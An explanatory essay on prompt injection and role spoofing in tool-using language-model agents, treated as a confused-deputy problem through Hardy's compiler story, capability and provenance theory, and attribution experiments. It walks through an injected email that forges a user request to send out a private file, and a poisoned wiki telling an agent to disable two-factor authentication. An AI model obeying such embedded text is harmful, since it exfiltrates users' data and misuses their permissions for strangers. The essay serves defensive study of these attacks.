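# How tool-using language-model agents misidentify who is instructing them, and why this is a confused-deputy problem

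## What an agent reads, and whose instructions it is meant to follow

A language-model agent is a large language model that uses tools, such as a mail account, a file store, a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps on someone's behalf. As it works, it reads text from the operator, which is the business that built the application and wrote its rules; from the user, who types the requests; and from whoever wrote the emails, web pages and documents it opens. Only some of these people, called its principals, are entitled to instruct it. In most products, the principals are the operator and the user. The company that trained the model has more authority than either.

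An agent that mistakes a stranger's text for its user's request will act on that text with the user's permissions, for example by sending a file or changing a setting that the stranger could not have sent or changed themselves. Security researchers have called this kind of flaw a confused deputy since 1988, when Norm Hardy used the name for a compiler that misused its own permissions in the same way.

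### The loop

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes how conversations and tool calls work. A conversation is a list of messages, each with content and a role, which is a label that records the source. The software around the model, rather than the model itself, assigns the role. One of the opening messages lists the available tools and explains how to address them. To use a tool, the model generates a message addressed to it. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation as a message with the role "tool", and runs the model again on the longer conversation. This repeats until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

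Suppose a user asks an agent with access to her mail and files to summarise her inbox. The agent calls the mail tool, which returns a dozen emails in a single tool message. Eleven are ordinary, but the twelfth is from a stranger. Its text seems to end, and is followed by text worded and laid out like a new request from the user to send one of her files to an outside address. When the software runs the model again, the model should produce a summary, perhaps with a warning about the twelfth email. If it instead produces a call to the mail tool to send the file, the software will carry out that call, and the mail server will receive a valid request from the user's account, with no record of which part of the conversation prompted it.

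### One stream of tokens

The list of messages exists only in the software. The model receives one long sequence of tokens, which are numbered words or pieces of words. Before every run, the software converts the whole conversation into this sequence using a fixed set of formatting rules called the chat template.

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* why this step can open a security hole. If the template marked the start and end of messages with ordinary characters, anyone who put those characters in an email could make it appear to end early and be followed by a new message from the user. They compare this to SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types database commands into a form and the database runs them.

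The remedy is to use special tokens, which are entries in the model's vocabulary that only the template can insert. The template opens each message with a special token, adds an ordinary word for the role, then the content, and closes with another special token. An outsider can type the characters engineers use to write a special token, but the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, will turn them into several ordinary tokens, as it would any other text. The typed marker looks the same as the real one on a screen, but the model receives different numbers for it.

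So the input always contains enough information to determine which message a passage belongs to. Edelman and colleagues describe how a model could do this by finding the most recent special token before the passage and reading the role word that follows it. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, would need only two layers for this. But the format doesn't force a model to learn this method. In ordinary training conversations, user messages sound like users and tool results look like tool results, so a model that went by style would also label nearly all of them correctly. The two methods give different answers only when somebody writes a tool result that sounds like a user.

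The guarantee also depends on the software having attached the right role. OpenAI defines its roles as follows, with the default authority of each.

| Role | What the message holds | Default authority |
|---|---|---|
| System | Text that OpenAI adds | Below the Spec's fixed "root" rules, above everyone else |
| Developer | Text from the builder of the application | Below system |
| User | Input from the end user, or other data supplied to the model | Below developer |
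| Assistant | The model's own earlier output | None |
| Tool | Output of a program, such as a web page or an inbox | None |

OpenAI's "developer" is the operator. With Anthropic's models, which have no developer role, the operator writes the system message. The user role holds the user's instructions, but also any data the application puts there. If an application pastes the text of an email into the user message, perhaps to save a tool call, a stranger's words get the user's label without any forgery. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds models, treats correct labelling as a security requirement because a model's training gives more influence to text with a privileged label.

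### The instruction hierarchy

Labels are of little use without a rule for how to treat the text they mark. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposes that when instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the more privileged source. System messages outrank user messages, which outrank tool outputs. The paper draws an analogy with operating systems, which reserve their most powerful mode, kernel mode, for trusted code. Language models at the time treated every instruction as if it ran in kernel mode, so an outsider whose text reached the model could gain free access to private data and functions.

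According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the 2024 work also included a method for training models to follow the rule. It generated synthetic examples of conflicting instructions and used them to train GPT-3.5, first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning from human feedback. OpenAI now trains its models to rank instructions by source, in the order system, developer, user, tool.

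The operating-system analogy helps explain the problem but is less useful for fixing it. A processor enforces kernel mode, so a program without that privilege cannot run a privileged instruction, however cleverly it is written. In a language model, the ranking is a learned tendency. Part of this tendency comes from deliberate training. *When Context Gets Root* attributes another part to ordinary training data, in which the model mostly obeys the text in privileged roles. Only experiments can show how often the tendency fails.

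A rule about conflicts between instructions also leaves a gap. In the inbox example, the user wants a summary, and the twelfth email contains an instruction to send out a file. An agent could do both without contradicting anybody. It should be stopped by a stronger principle, that text in an email has no authority to instruct the agent, whether or not it conflicts with the user's request.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

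OpenAI adopted that stronger principle. Under the 2025 Spec, tool outputs, file attachments, images and quoted text in any message have "no authority by default", and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. But a principal can give them authority, explicitly or implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to follow the instruction file in the project. OpenAI therefore wants the model to ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended, and ask before following any that might be intended but could do serious harm. In other cases, the model may act on its best guess if it flags the assumption prominently. It should also consider where the text came from, trusting an instruction file in the working directory more than a stray text file in a downloads folder, and giving no trust to a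 random web page.

Two of OpenAI's worked cases show how difficult this can be. In one, a user pastes in an article on productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The article ends with a postscript asking the agent to search the user's mail for social security numbers and forward what it finds. The message correctly has the user role because the user sent it, but the user did not write all of it. OpenAI wants the model to work out where the pasted text begins and ends, and to ask before acting on the postscript. In the other case, a user tells the agent to follow the security procedures on a company wiki, but an attacker has added instructions to the page to switch off two-factor authentication and give outsiders administrator rights. The user has delegated authority to the page, so the agent has to notice that the delegation does not cover the added instructions.

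OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, reorganising it around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the chain of command, OpenAI's name for its ranking of authority, "fundamentally unchanged". Manipulation by third parties did become a separate risk category. The revision also adds a section on memories, earlier conversations and context from tools, according to KIberblick's German report *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). The Spec sets out how models ought to behave, and the same report notes that OpenAI still describes its production models as not yet fully reflecting it.

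Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which it uses to train its Claude models. It recognises Anthropic, operators and users as Claude's principals. Claude should treat instructions from any other source, including documents, search results and tool results, as information and not as directives. Anthropic gives an example similar to the inbox one. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not carry them out, but should consider the fact that the email contains them when deciding what its principals would want.

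The two companies have nearly the same rule for instructions in tool outputs, but they differ more over unverified claims of identity. In OpenAI's scheme, an instruction takes its authority from the message that contains it. An email presented as coming from the user therefore still has no authority, and a user who claims to be the developer still has only a user's authority. OpenAI concedes that when a developer calls the model directly, the model cannot know whether there is a separate end user.

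Anthropic also defines operators and users by their part in the conversation, not by what sort of entity they are, but it leaves more to the model's discretion. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It should examine requests to loosen its behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful, so a false claim of authority gets less scrutiny when it supports extra caution. Claude can treat a user's claim to be a doctor, for example, as evidence, to be weighed against the knowledge that people pose as doctors. Mowshowitz says that, in general, OpenAI relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October revision widened this difference.

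The difference hardly matters in the inbox example. Both companies deny the twelfth email any authority, but their rules work only if the model recognises the fabricated request as part of that email. Neither company's rule gives the model a password or signature to check. OpenAI warns developers that if they insert outside text without clear formatting, it may be "extremely difficult" for the model to tell that text from the developer's own instructions.

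### Prompt injection and jailbreaking

The attack in the twelfth email is a prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in text that an agent will read, so that the agent obeys a person who is not its principal. Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get around the model's rules, for instance by inventing a scenario in which a forbidden answer would be harmless. In a plain jailbreak, the user is a principal and is correctly labelled as one, and the dispute is over what a user may have. In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone else, and the user is usually the victim.

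Edelman and colleagues distinguish role spoofing from the many attacks that try to make a model ignore or forget the instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions take priority. Role spoofing means making text in a tool output pass for a message from the user. It relies on the hierarchy, because it works only if the model obeys users. Training a model to follow its user more faithfully is therefore no defence against role spoofing and, if anything, gives attackers more reason to forge user messages.

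Jailbreaks and prompt injection overlap. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a system prompt or the model's own earlier replies. The user is still a principal, but is claiming authority that belongs to someone else.

### Three ways to go wrong

If the agent in the example sends the file, the model may have treated the end of the twelfth email as a new message from the user, an error that Ye and colleagues call role confusion. The rest of its conduct would then be in order, because a user may well ask for one of her own files to go to an outside address. A better ranking of sources would not have helped, because the model followed the ranking correctly but attributed the text to the wrong source.

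The agent may also have identified the source correctly and obeyed anyway. In that case, the model treated the passage as part of an email but still responded to an imperative sentence as it usually does. The fault would then be that the model doesn't follow the hierarchy firmly enough, and clearer labels would do little because it had already read the label correctly.

The file has gone in either case, and Ye and colleagues point out that a model's output alone cannot show which of the two happened. Good behaviour is just as ambiguous. A model may ignore the email because it recognises the text as tool output, or because requests for private files resemble attacks from its training. Only recognising the text as tool output would protect it against a kind of attack that was not in its training.

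In the remaining failure, the agent correctly identifies who is speaking but misjudges what that person is entitled to. Say the twelfth email comes from the user's actual colleague, who asks under her own name for the salary spreadsheet. The agent sends it, wrongly assuming that colleagues may see each other's files. OpenAI includes a milder case in the Spec. A shop's agent has no permission to offer free shipping, and its developer lets customers' saved preferences affect the style of its replies but not their substance. In their preferences, one customer asks for a polite closing phrase and for any shipping discount they request. Although the customer clearly wrote both instructions, the agent should use the phrase but still charge for shipping.

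OpenAI's more general answer is that an agent and its user should agree on a scope of autonomy before a long task: which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what costs and side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. OpenAI likens this to least privilege and capability-based security, two ideas from software security. Least privilege means granting a program no more access than its task needs. In capability-based security, a program can use a resource only if it holds an unforgeable reference to it. Both ideas concern permissions, but a role label, however reliable, shows only who sent the request for the spreadsheet, not whether that person may have it.

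## The confused deputy, and whether a language-model agent is one

A permission check can work as designed and still let a stranger do harm if it checks the wrong party. This happened in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, when a compiler overwrote the billing records. Hardy described the incident in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which gave the problem its name. He calls the story "nearly true" because he changed inessential details.

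### Hardy's compiler

A compiler translates code that programmers write into code a machine can run. Tymshare kept its compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could give it the name of a file for debugging output. Hardy and his colleagues had also changed the compiler to collect statistics on which features of the language people used. The compiler wrote these to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. They therefore gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to files in its own directory.

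SYSX also held BILL, the file of billing information. The loss happened in four steps.

1. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file ran the compiler and gave that name as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing.
3. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, found the home files license, and opened the file.
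4. The compiler wrote the debugging output over the billing information.

The check in step 3 correctly established that the compiler could write in SYSX. No part of the system checked whether the customer could.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but the directory did not yet have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and somebody with proper access to SYSX might want the output there. It could refuse to write to BILL by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever the company added one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until the team granted the license, and a programmer would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a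 file to notice the problem.

A narrower license would not have been enough either. If the license had covered only STAT, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy reminds readers looking for another solution that STAT needs protection too.

Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. Customers who ran it gave it their own authority, and the license gave it the company's authority over SYSX. The programmers meant the compiler to use the customer's authority for debugging output and the license for statistics, but it "had no way of expressing these intents" because a request to open a file could not specify which authority to use.

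Tymshare's first remedy was a new system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing one of its two authorities before opening a file. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and permissions protected more than files, so the changes spread through the system. The rules for opening a file were already complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s the last time Hardy wrote them down.

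Hardy came to prefer a remedy called the capability, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and permits its use. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT. A customer who wants debugging output passes the compiler a capability for the file that should receive it. The compiler writes its statistics through the company's capability and the debugging output through the customer's, and the operating system no longer has to compare file names with permissions. A customer who may not write to BILL has no capability for it and so cannot pass one to the compiler. Hardy and his colleagues later built an operating system, KeyKOS, on this principle.

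### Designation and ambient authority

Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, distinguish two features of Tymshare's system that made the mistake possible. One is ambient authority, which a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens by itself for anyone permitted to enter. For example, a Unix program opens a file by supplying a file name and no credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the permissions the program already has.

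The other feature is that a customer could designate a file, such as the billing file, by typing its name, without having any right to it. The customer supplied the designation, the company supplied the authority, and the operating system combined them. The capability systems that Miller and colleagues favour prevent this with a property they call "no designation without authority", which means that any reference to a resource must carry permission to use it.

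Removing ambient authority lets a program keep its purposes apart, but the program still has to do so. Miller and colleagues imagine a deputy with a ring of keys, each labelled with its purpose. The deputy is safe as long as it uses each key only for its labelled purpose. If it instead tries every key in a door until one fits, an attacker can confuse it again.

### What gets lost between three parties

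Most systems still record permissions in access control lists, which state who may use each resource. Close's *ACLs Don't* (HP Laboratories, 2009) argues that this model cannot make correct decisions when more than two principals interact, because the information it needs is not carried from one message to the next. If a customer writes to a file directly, the customer both chooses the file and sends the request, so checking the sender's permissions is enough. If the request goes through a compiler, the operating system checks the compiler's permissions and has no record that the customer chose the file.

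Close was writing about the web. In cross-site request forgery, a page on one site makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site, such as a bank, where the visitor is logged in. In clickjacking, a page places an invisible copy of another site's button over something the visitor wants to click. *The Confused Deputy rides again!*, an article on Close's Waterken website, traces both attacks to cookies, the stored data a browser sends to show that its user has logged in. The browser attaches them to every request for a site, whether the user or some other page caused it. The article recommends putting an unguessable secret in the web address or form. A hostile page whose author doesn't know the secret can't produce a request the bank will accept, so the secret works as a capability.

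Another idea was to reconstruct the missing information by examining the chain of callers behind each request. In a message quoted by van Kesteren (2009), Close objected that a browser distinguishes only between sites, so several small programs from different authors on the same page look like one caller. Van Kesteren replied that developers could put each program in a sandboxed frame with its own identity. That would work for parties a developer can separate in advance, but an agent's mail tool may return a dozen strangers' emails in a single message with a single label.

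### A formal definition

These arguments were informal. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk (2016) gave what they believe is the first formal definition of a program free from confused-deputy attacks. They then used it to test whether capabilities prevent all such attacks.

They work with a small programming language in which pieces of code run one after another, each with some principal's authority. "Principal" has a broader meaning here than in discussions of agents and can refer to a user, a function or a section of code. The principals form a lattice, an ordering by authority in which two principals need not rank above or below each other, but any two have a greatest lower bound. Every storage location r has an owner, O(r), and code running as principal P may write to r only if P ranks at least as high as the owner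 (P ≥ O(r)).

A system can enforce this rule in two ways. Under access control, code can hold a reference to any location, and the system checks permission when the code tries to write. Under capabilities, the system checks earlier, so code can never obtain a write reference that it isn't allowed to use. Both methods stop code from writing where its own rank forbids, but neither helps in Hardy's case, because the compiler's rank allowed it to write to the billing file.

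The definition therefore concerns influence as well as rank. It takes a program with a gap that an attacker can fill with any code, running at the attacker's own rank, and a set of locations that the attacker would like to change. The program is free from confused-deputy attacks if, whatever code the attacker inserts, at least one of these conditions holds for each location:

- **No control.** The location would have ended up with the same value whatever the attacker had inserted.
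- **No need of a deputy.** The attacker could have written that final value there directly.

Hardy's compiler fails on both counts. The final contents of the billing file depend on the program the customer submitted, and the customer could not have written to the file directly.

Applied strictly, the definition would also rule out useful programs. For example, customers of a paid compiler legitimately affect the billing file when they submit a longer program, even though they aren't allowed to write to the file themselves. Rajani and colleagues therefore let the programmer mark code as endorsed, to show that the deputy is acting on someone else's input on purpose, and the definition excludes endorsed code.

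Capabilities don't prevent every attack. Suppose a program keeps a ledger that its customers cannot write to. In one version, the customer chooses where the output goes and passes a reference to the ledger. This is explicit designation, because the deputy gets the reference from the attacker. Capabilities stop it, since a customer can never hold a write reference to the ledger. In another version, the program always writes to the ledger through its own reference but copies the amount from a form the customer filled in. The customer passes no reference but still decides what the ledger will contain, which Rajani and colleagues call implicit designation. Capabilities don't stop it, because the program is allowed to use that reference. The attacker's influence can be smaller still, as when the program writes either 41 or 42 depending on the customer's yes-or-no answer.

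Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities are sufficient to prevent confused-deputy attacks under strict conditions. The privileged code must contain no reference to any location that the attacker wants to change but cannot write to, and no such reference may be in storage when the program starts. Endorsed code is exempt. In effect, the deputy must have no privileges that an attacker would want to misuse, and they concede that this makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

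Their alternative is provenance tracking. The system keeps the ordinary access check and also labels each value with the greatest lower bound of the principals whose data went into it. Unless the code is endorsed, it can write a value to a location only if the value's label also ranks at least as high as the location's owner. In the full version, labels also cover control flow, so if an attacker's answer determined which line of the program runs, whatever that line writes takes the attacker's label.

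| Mechanism | Attacker passes a reference to a protected file | Deputy copies the attacker's value into a protected file | Attacker's answer decides which fixed value the deputy writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | Allows the attack | Allows the attack | Allows the attack |
| Capabilities | Stops it | Allows the attack | Allows the attack |
| Provenance of values only | Stops it | Stops it | Allows the attack |
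| Full provenance | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |

Full tracking prevents every confused-deputy attack that can be written in the language, with no conditions on the program or the contents of storage. It is slower to run, and it halts code that copies low-ranked data to a higher-ranked location even when there is no attacker.

### The inbox in these terms

In the inbox example, the twelfth email ends with a forged request to send out one of the user's files. The agent uses her account, so it has her permissions.

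| Action | Sender | User | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a message in the user's inbox | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the inbox | No | Yes | Yes |
| Read the user's files | No | Yes | Yes |
| Send mail from the user's account | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decide what the agent should do | No | Yes | No |

When the model calls the file tool to read the file, the tool checks whether this account may read it. When the model then calls the mail tool to send the file, that tool checks whether the account may send mail. Both checks pass, and both tools correctly apply the rows of the table that concern them. The user and the agent differ only on the last row, which neither tool checks. The tools could not check it, because a tool call contains only the tool's name and some arguments, such as a file name and an address. Close argues that the information needed to check that row is lost when a third party is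 involved.

The agent made the call because the model attributed the text to the wrong source, and the call succeeded because the agent had ambient authority. Changing either would have prevented the leak. If the model had recognised the text as part of an email and given it no authority, it would have produced a summary. If the model had taken the text for the user's request, but its mail tool could send only to the user's own address, it would have mailed the file to its owner. And if the agent had to state whose authority it was using, as Tymshare's compiler eventually could, a request made on the sender's authority would fail.

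Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, similarly describe prompt injection as untrusted tool content that borrows the human user's authority. They point out that an inbox is both a resource an agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. They therefore propose checking at every tool call whether the right principal authorised that action for that task, not only whether the agent holds a valid credential.

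The agent is also a confused deputy under the formal definition. The user's outgoing mail is a location that she owns and the sender cannot write to directly, so the sender needed a deputy. The sender had control over that location because what the agent sent depended on the sender's text.

The definition also covers harmless cases. If the agent saves an accurate summary of the inbox to one of the user's files, its contents depend on what twelve other people wrote, though none of them had permission to write to that file. Someone has to endorse the summary but not the outgoing file. In a compiler, a programmer can mark the relevant lines in advance, but an agent's user asks for something different every day, so her request has to determine which influence is wanted.

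Capabilities would help less than they did at Tymshare. They would stop the sender from making a file available to the agent just by naming it. But a general assistant needs access to many of its user's files and to her outgoing mail, so it already has the access the theft requires, and the email only has to influence how the agent uses it. In a mailing-list discussion that Karp (2026) opened, titled *Confused deputy*, William Leslie described how to build a confused deputy inside a capability system. The deputy puts its capabilities in a table and lets the client choose one. An agent comes close to this when its model picks from a list of tools after reading a stranger's text.

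Tasks with many steps make the problem worse. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) argues that capabilities solve it for a single request, but that in a longer task a program may hold several unrelated authorities at once. The paper's condition for valid behaviour is that every privilege used during the task must belong to the set the original request started with. In the inbox example, this condition gives the right answer only if somebody can tell which request each step came from. If the agent treats the fabricated passage as a new request from the user, all her privileges become available again.

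Rajani and colleagues' guarantees cover control over writing but not over reading. *DelegateGuard* (2026) separately proves that if a monitor cannot see what is sent or how much, it cannot stop a leak to a destination that is both authorised and visible to outsiders.

### Whether the old repair carries over

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that web developers use to stop SQL injection. With those queries, the database never interprets a visitor's text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training it to prioritise real instructions, or marking which passages are data, adds a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore recommends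 treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but on this account they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging, and may have to do without the model where the remaining risk is too high.

This slightly overstates the problem with what the model receives. Special tokens, which outsiders cannot type, mark where each message starts and ends, so language models already have one part of the SQL repair. But David C is right about enforcement, because a model can still act on an instruction inside a correctly marked tool message.

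Hardy's solution is also hard to transfer to agents because it depends on the program using each capability correctly. The compiler's code always wrote debugging output through the customer's reference and statistics through the company's, and a programmer could confirm this by reading the code. In Miller and colleagues' analogy, the compiler could be relied on to use each key for its labelled purpose. An agent's model chooses a tool and a file after reading everything in its input, including the attacker's text, and nobody can confirm by inspecting its weights that it will always choose properly. If an engineer gave it one set of capabilities for the user's requests and another for requests found in email, the model would still have to decide which set the end of the twelfth email called for, and the attacker is trying to corrupt that judgement.

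The argument is weaker against fixes made outside the model. In the discussion that Karp opened, Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, wrote that the attack, despite its name, "has nothing to do with confusing the deputy". A model could be as easily confused as David C fears and still do no harm if the software around it limited any action resulting from the sender's text to the sender's own authority.

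David C recommends a rule, taken from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A model that reads mail from strangers should therefore have no privileged tools. This is close to provenance tracking with the whole model treated as one value. Anything a model generates may depend on any earlier token, so once a stranger's email is in the input, every later output has to take the stranger's label. If the software applies the rule to every subsequent tool call, the limit on privileges holds even when the model misidentifies who is instructing it.

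The drawback of provenance tracking also carries over to language-model agents, and is more serious there. An assistant that loses access to files and outgoing mail when it opens the first email cannot reply to any email. Designs such as CaMeL try to recover some of the lost usefulness by tracking data sources in finer detail, in software outside the model.

Whether all such restrictions solve the confused-deputy problem depends on how one defines it. In another discussion, which Miller (2026) opened as *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy*, Karp complained that people keep offering least privilege as an answer. He thinks it solves other problems and has nothing to do with this one. The statistics file supports his view, since the compiler needed permission to write to STAT and a customer could have abused that permission. Willison and Bista's rule suits this problem better than least privilege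 because it makes an agent's permissions depend on whose text it has read.

### Trojan horses and deceived employees

One could object that an injected email is better described as a Trojan horse, which Hardy mentions as the "companion problem" to the confused deputy. A Trojan horse is a program that abuses the authority it gets from the person who runs it. On this reading, the email is the hostile program and the agent is the machine that runs it. The comparison also fits the source of the agent's authority better. Hardy's compiler was confused because it had authority from two sources, but all the agent's authority over mail and files comes from the user, and the sender supplies only instructions.

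Hardy wanted the compiler to be able to identify whose authority it was using to open the file. That question still applies to the agent, though the answer is simple when the request is the sender's. The web browser is a closer precedent than the compiler. Like the agent, it holds its user's logins and takes instructions from pages written by strangers, and Close's Waterken article classes it as a confused deputy. The Trojan horse is more useful as a guide to precautions. If anyone who gets text into the input may in effect reprogram the agent, a designer should consider what a hostile agent could do with the same tools. David C gives similar advice, putting the possible impact at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

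Many people find it more natural to compare the agent to a deceived employee. Stack Overflow's *ai agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) describes a night guard who opens the vault for anyone who phones and claims that the boss sent them. The guard is lied to, whereas nobody lied to the compiler in Hardy's story. The customer openly named a file, and the compiler had no information, true or false, about whose file it was. Role spoofing is closer to the guard's case in this respect, because it depends on a false appearance of identity. The guard comparison also suggests remedies, such as better training and calling the boss to check, and both have counterparts for agents.

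However, most definitions don't require the deputy to believe anything, so the guard is a confused deputy under them too. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) sets four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a result. Rajani and colleagues describe the deputy in their introduction as thinking that it acts on its own authority, but their formal definition refers only to what ends up in storage.

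The four conditions are too broad. Everyone who ran Tymshare's compiler caused it to write to the statistics file, which they had no permission to write to, but the compiler was designed to do this. A definition needs something like endorsement to distinguish this intended write from the loss of the billing file.

A subtler objection is that Hardy's customer brought a request to the compiler, whereas the agent fetched the inbox's contents itself. Capability researchers argued over a similar case in a thread that Karp (2025) titled *Is this a confused deputy?* In that case, Alice keeps a file for each letter of the alphabet and asks Bob's service which files a given word belongs in. If Bob names some other file, Alice will use her own permissions to overwrite it.

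Gernot Heiser answered that Alice had trusted Bob with her data, which makes him a "malicious trustee". Another participant thought the deciding factor was that Alice had asked for the answer and so could check it. Mike Stay still considered Alice to be Bob's deputy. Karp saw no important difference from Hardy's case, since one party still designates a file that another party writes to, and the same solution works. Alice can give Bob capabilities for the letter files, so that he can answer only with one of those.

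Heiser's description fits the example in OpenAI's Spec where an attacker has altered a company wiki. The user told the agent to follow the wiki page, so she had given the people who write it some say over what the agent did. The description doesn't fit the inbox, because the user never trusted the people who write to her to choose anything.

### Confused deputies that know who is speaking

Role confusion is one way an agent can become a confused deputy. *AI Injection Attacks* (2025) describes this happening when an agent mistakes web content for its user's instructions. But an agent can also become a confused deputy while knowing who is instructing it. Suppose the colleague writes under her own name to ask for the salary spreadsheet. She isn't allowed to read it, but the agent is, and it sends her the file because she asked. All four conditions in *Proof-of-Continuity* hold, even though the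 agent knew who she was. They also hold if the agent recognises the end of the twelfth email as a stranger's text and obeys it anyway.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the confused-deputy problem as an agent acting on an unauthorised request, without mentioning mistaken identity. It adds that the problem isn't specific to AI, but that language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority of the user who prompts them.

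*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to distinguish the cases. It requires a secure action to have several properties, including source authorisation, meaning that the instruction came from an authenticated source, and data isolation, meaning that information moves only where permissions allow. A graph records these permissions, linking user A to A's calendar but not to B's. If A logs in and asks for B's calendar, the request satisfies source authorisation, but an agent that hands over the calendar violates data isolation. An agent that obeys an ordinary injected email violates source authorisation and a further requirement that each action serve the user's task.

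Role confusion can also occur without a confused deputy. Suppose an agent's only tool is a browser that is not logged in to anything, and it mistakes a line on a web page for its user's request to open another public page. The agent has misjudged who was speaking, but whoever wrote the line could have opened that page themselves. Measuring how often a model misattributes messages therefore does not establish how often attacks do damage, or vice versa.

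## Experiments that ask models who sent a message

The most direct way to find out who a model thinks is speaking is to ask it. In October 2026, Edelman and colleagues did this with a range of commercial and open models. They showed each model a conversation, picked out a passage whose sender the researchers knew, and asked where it came from. A simple method always gives the right answer, but the models rarely seemed to use it.

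### The correct method and two substitutes

The correct way to tell who sent a passage is to find the last real special token before the passage and read the role word that follows that token. Everything in the twelfth email is tool output by this method, including the ending that looks like a new request from the user.

Edelman and colleagues prove that two layers are enough by constructing such a network with one attention head per layer. An attention head gathers information from earlier positions in the text. In the first layer, each token gathers information about the token just before it, which marks a role word such as "user" if it directly follows a real start token. The second layer finds the most recent marked role word. It does not select a role word that a stranger typed into an email, because no real start token directly precedes that word. The proof covers every conversation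 up to a chosen maximum length, as long as the attacker cannot insert real special tokens.

A model could instead judge by content, a method that works equally well on a conversation with no markers at all. The same two-layer network can carry it out with different weights. Suppose that users pick each word x with probability D_u(x) and tools with probability D_t(x). The network gives each word the score

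ℓ(x) = log(D_u(x) / D_t(x)),

which is positive for words that users favour and negative for words that tools favour. It averages the scores of nearby words and picks "user" if the result is above zero. Under the conditions of the proof, the chance of a mistake shrinks exponentially as the network averages over more words. But a stranger who writes like a user gets a user's score.

The other substitute is surface structure. The network uses the nearest role word that appears to open a message, whether the marker in front of it is a special token or an imitation in ordinary characters. A stranger can therefore mislead the network by typing a convincing message boundary, but not merely by writing like a user.

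In the construction, the network bases its verdict on the sum (1 − w) × content score + w × role word, where "user" counts as +1 and "tool" as −1. As w rises from 0 to 1, the verdict goes from depending only on content to depending only on the role word. Another weight, η, sets how much an imitation start marker counts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a real one). The correct method and the surface method differ only in η.

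| Method | Ordinary conversation | Misleading content | Fake structure | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Judge by surface structure | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Use real special tokens only | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The entries for content hold with high probability, and the others always hold.

### "Who Said What"

Edelman and colleagues devised a test called "Who Said What" to find out which methods existing models use to tell who sent a message. They put a conversation into the model's input and choose a snippet, a few tokens that appear together only once. They then add a user message asking whether the message containing the snippet was a tool result, and compare the model's scores for "Yes" and "No" with the correct answer. The model has no task to complete and no tools to misuse, so the test isolates attribution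 from the rest of an agent's work.

One condition tests whether models rely on content to identify who sent a message. The researchers take ordinary agent conversations and paste the contents of several consecutive messages into one, without markers between them. A tool message might then contain a tool result, the assistant's reply and the user's next question. They ask the model who sent a passage in the middle, where the style suggests one role and the message's label records another.

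The other condition tests for reliance on surface structure. Every message contains random web text, so style gives no clue about who sent it. The researchers surround some of the text inside a message with imitation markers and role words. They tried a range of imitations on each model and kept the one that misled it most.

Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever erred on misleading content but failed on fake structure. GPT-5.4 erred more often on misleading content than on fake structure. The GPT-5.4 result is more convincing because the researchers searched for the best fake structure but used only one form of misleading content, which should have made errors on fake structure somewhat more likely.

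Ye and colleagues measured attribution inside models and found that when a message's style conflicts with its role tags, the models attribute it by style. Gemini 3.6 Flash does not fit that pattern, at least when asked who sent a message.

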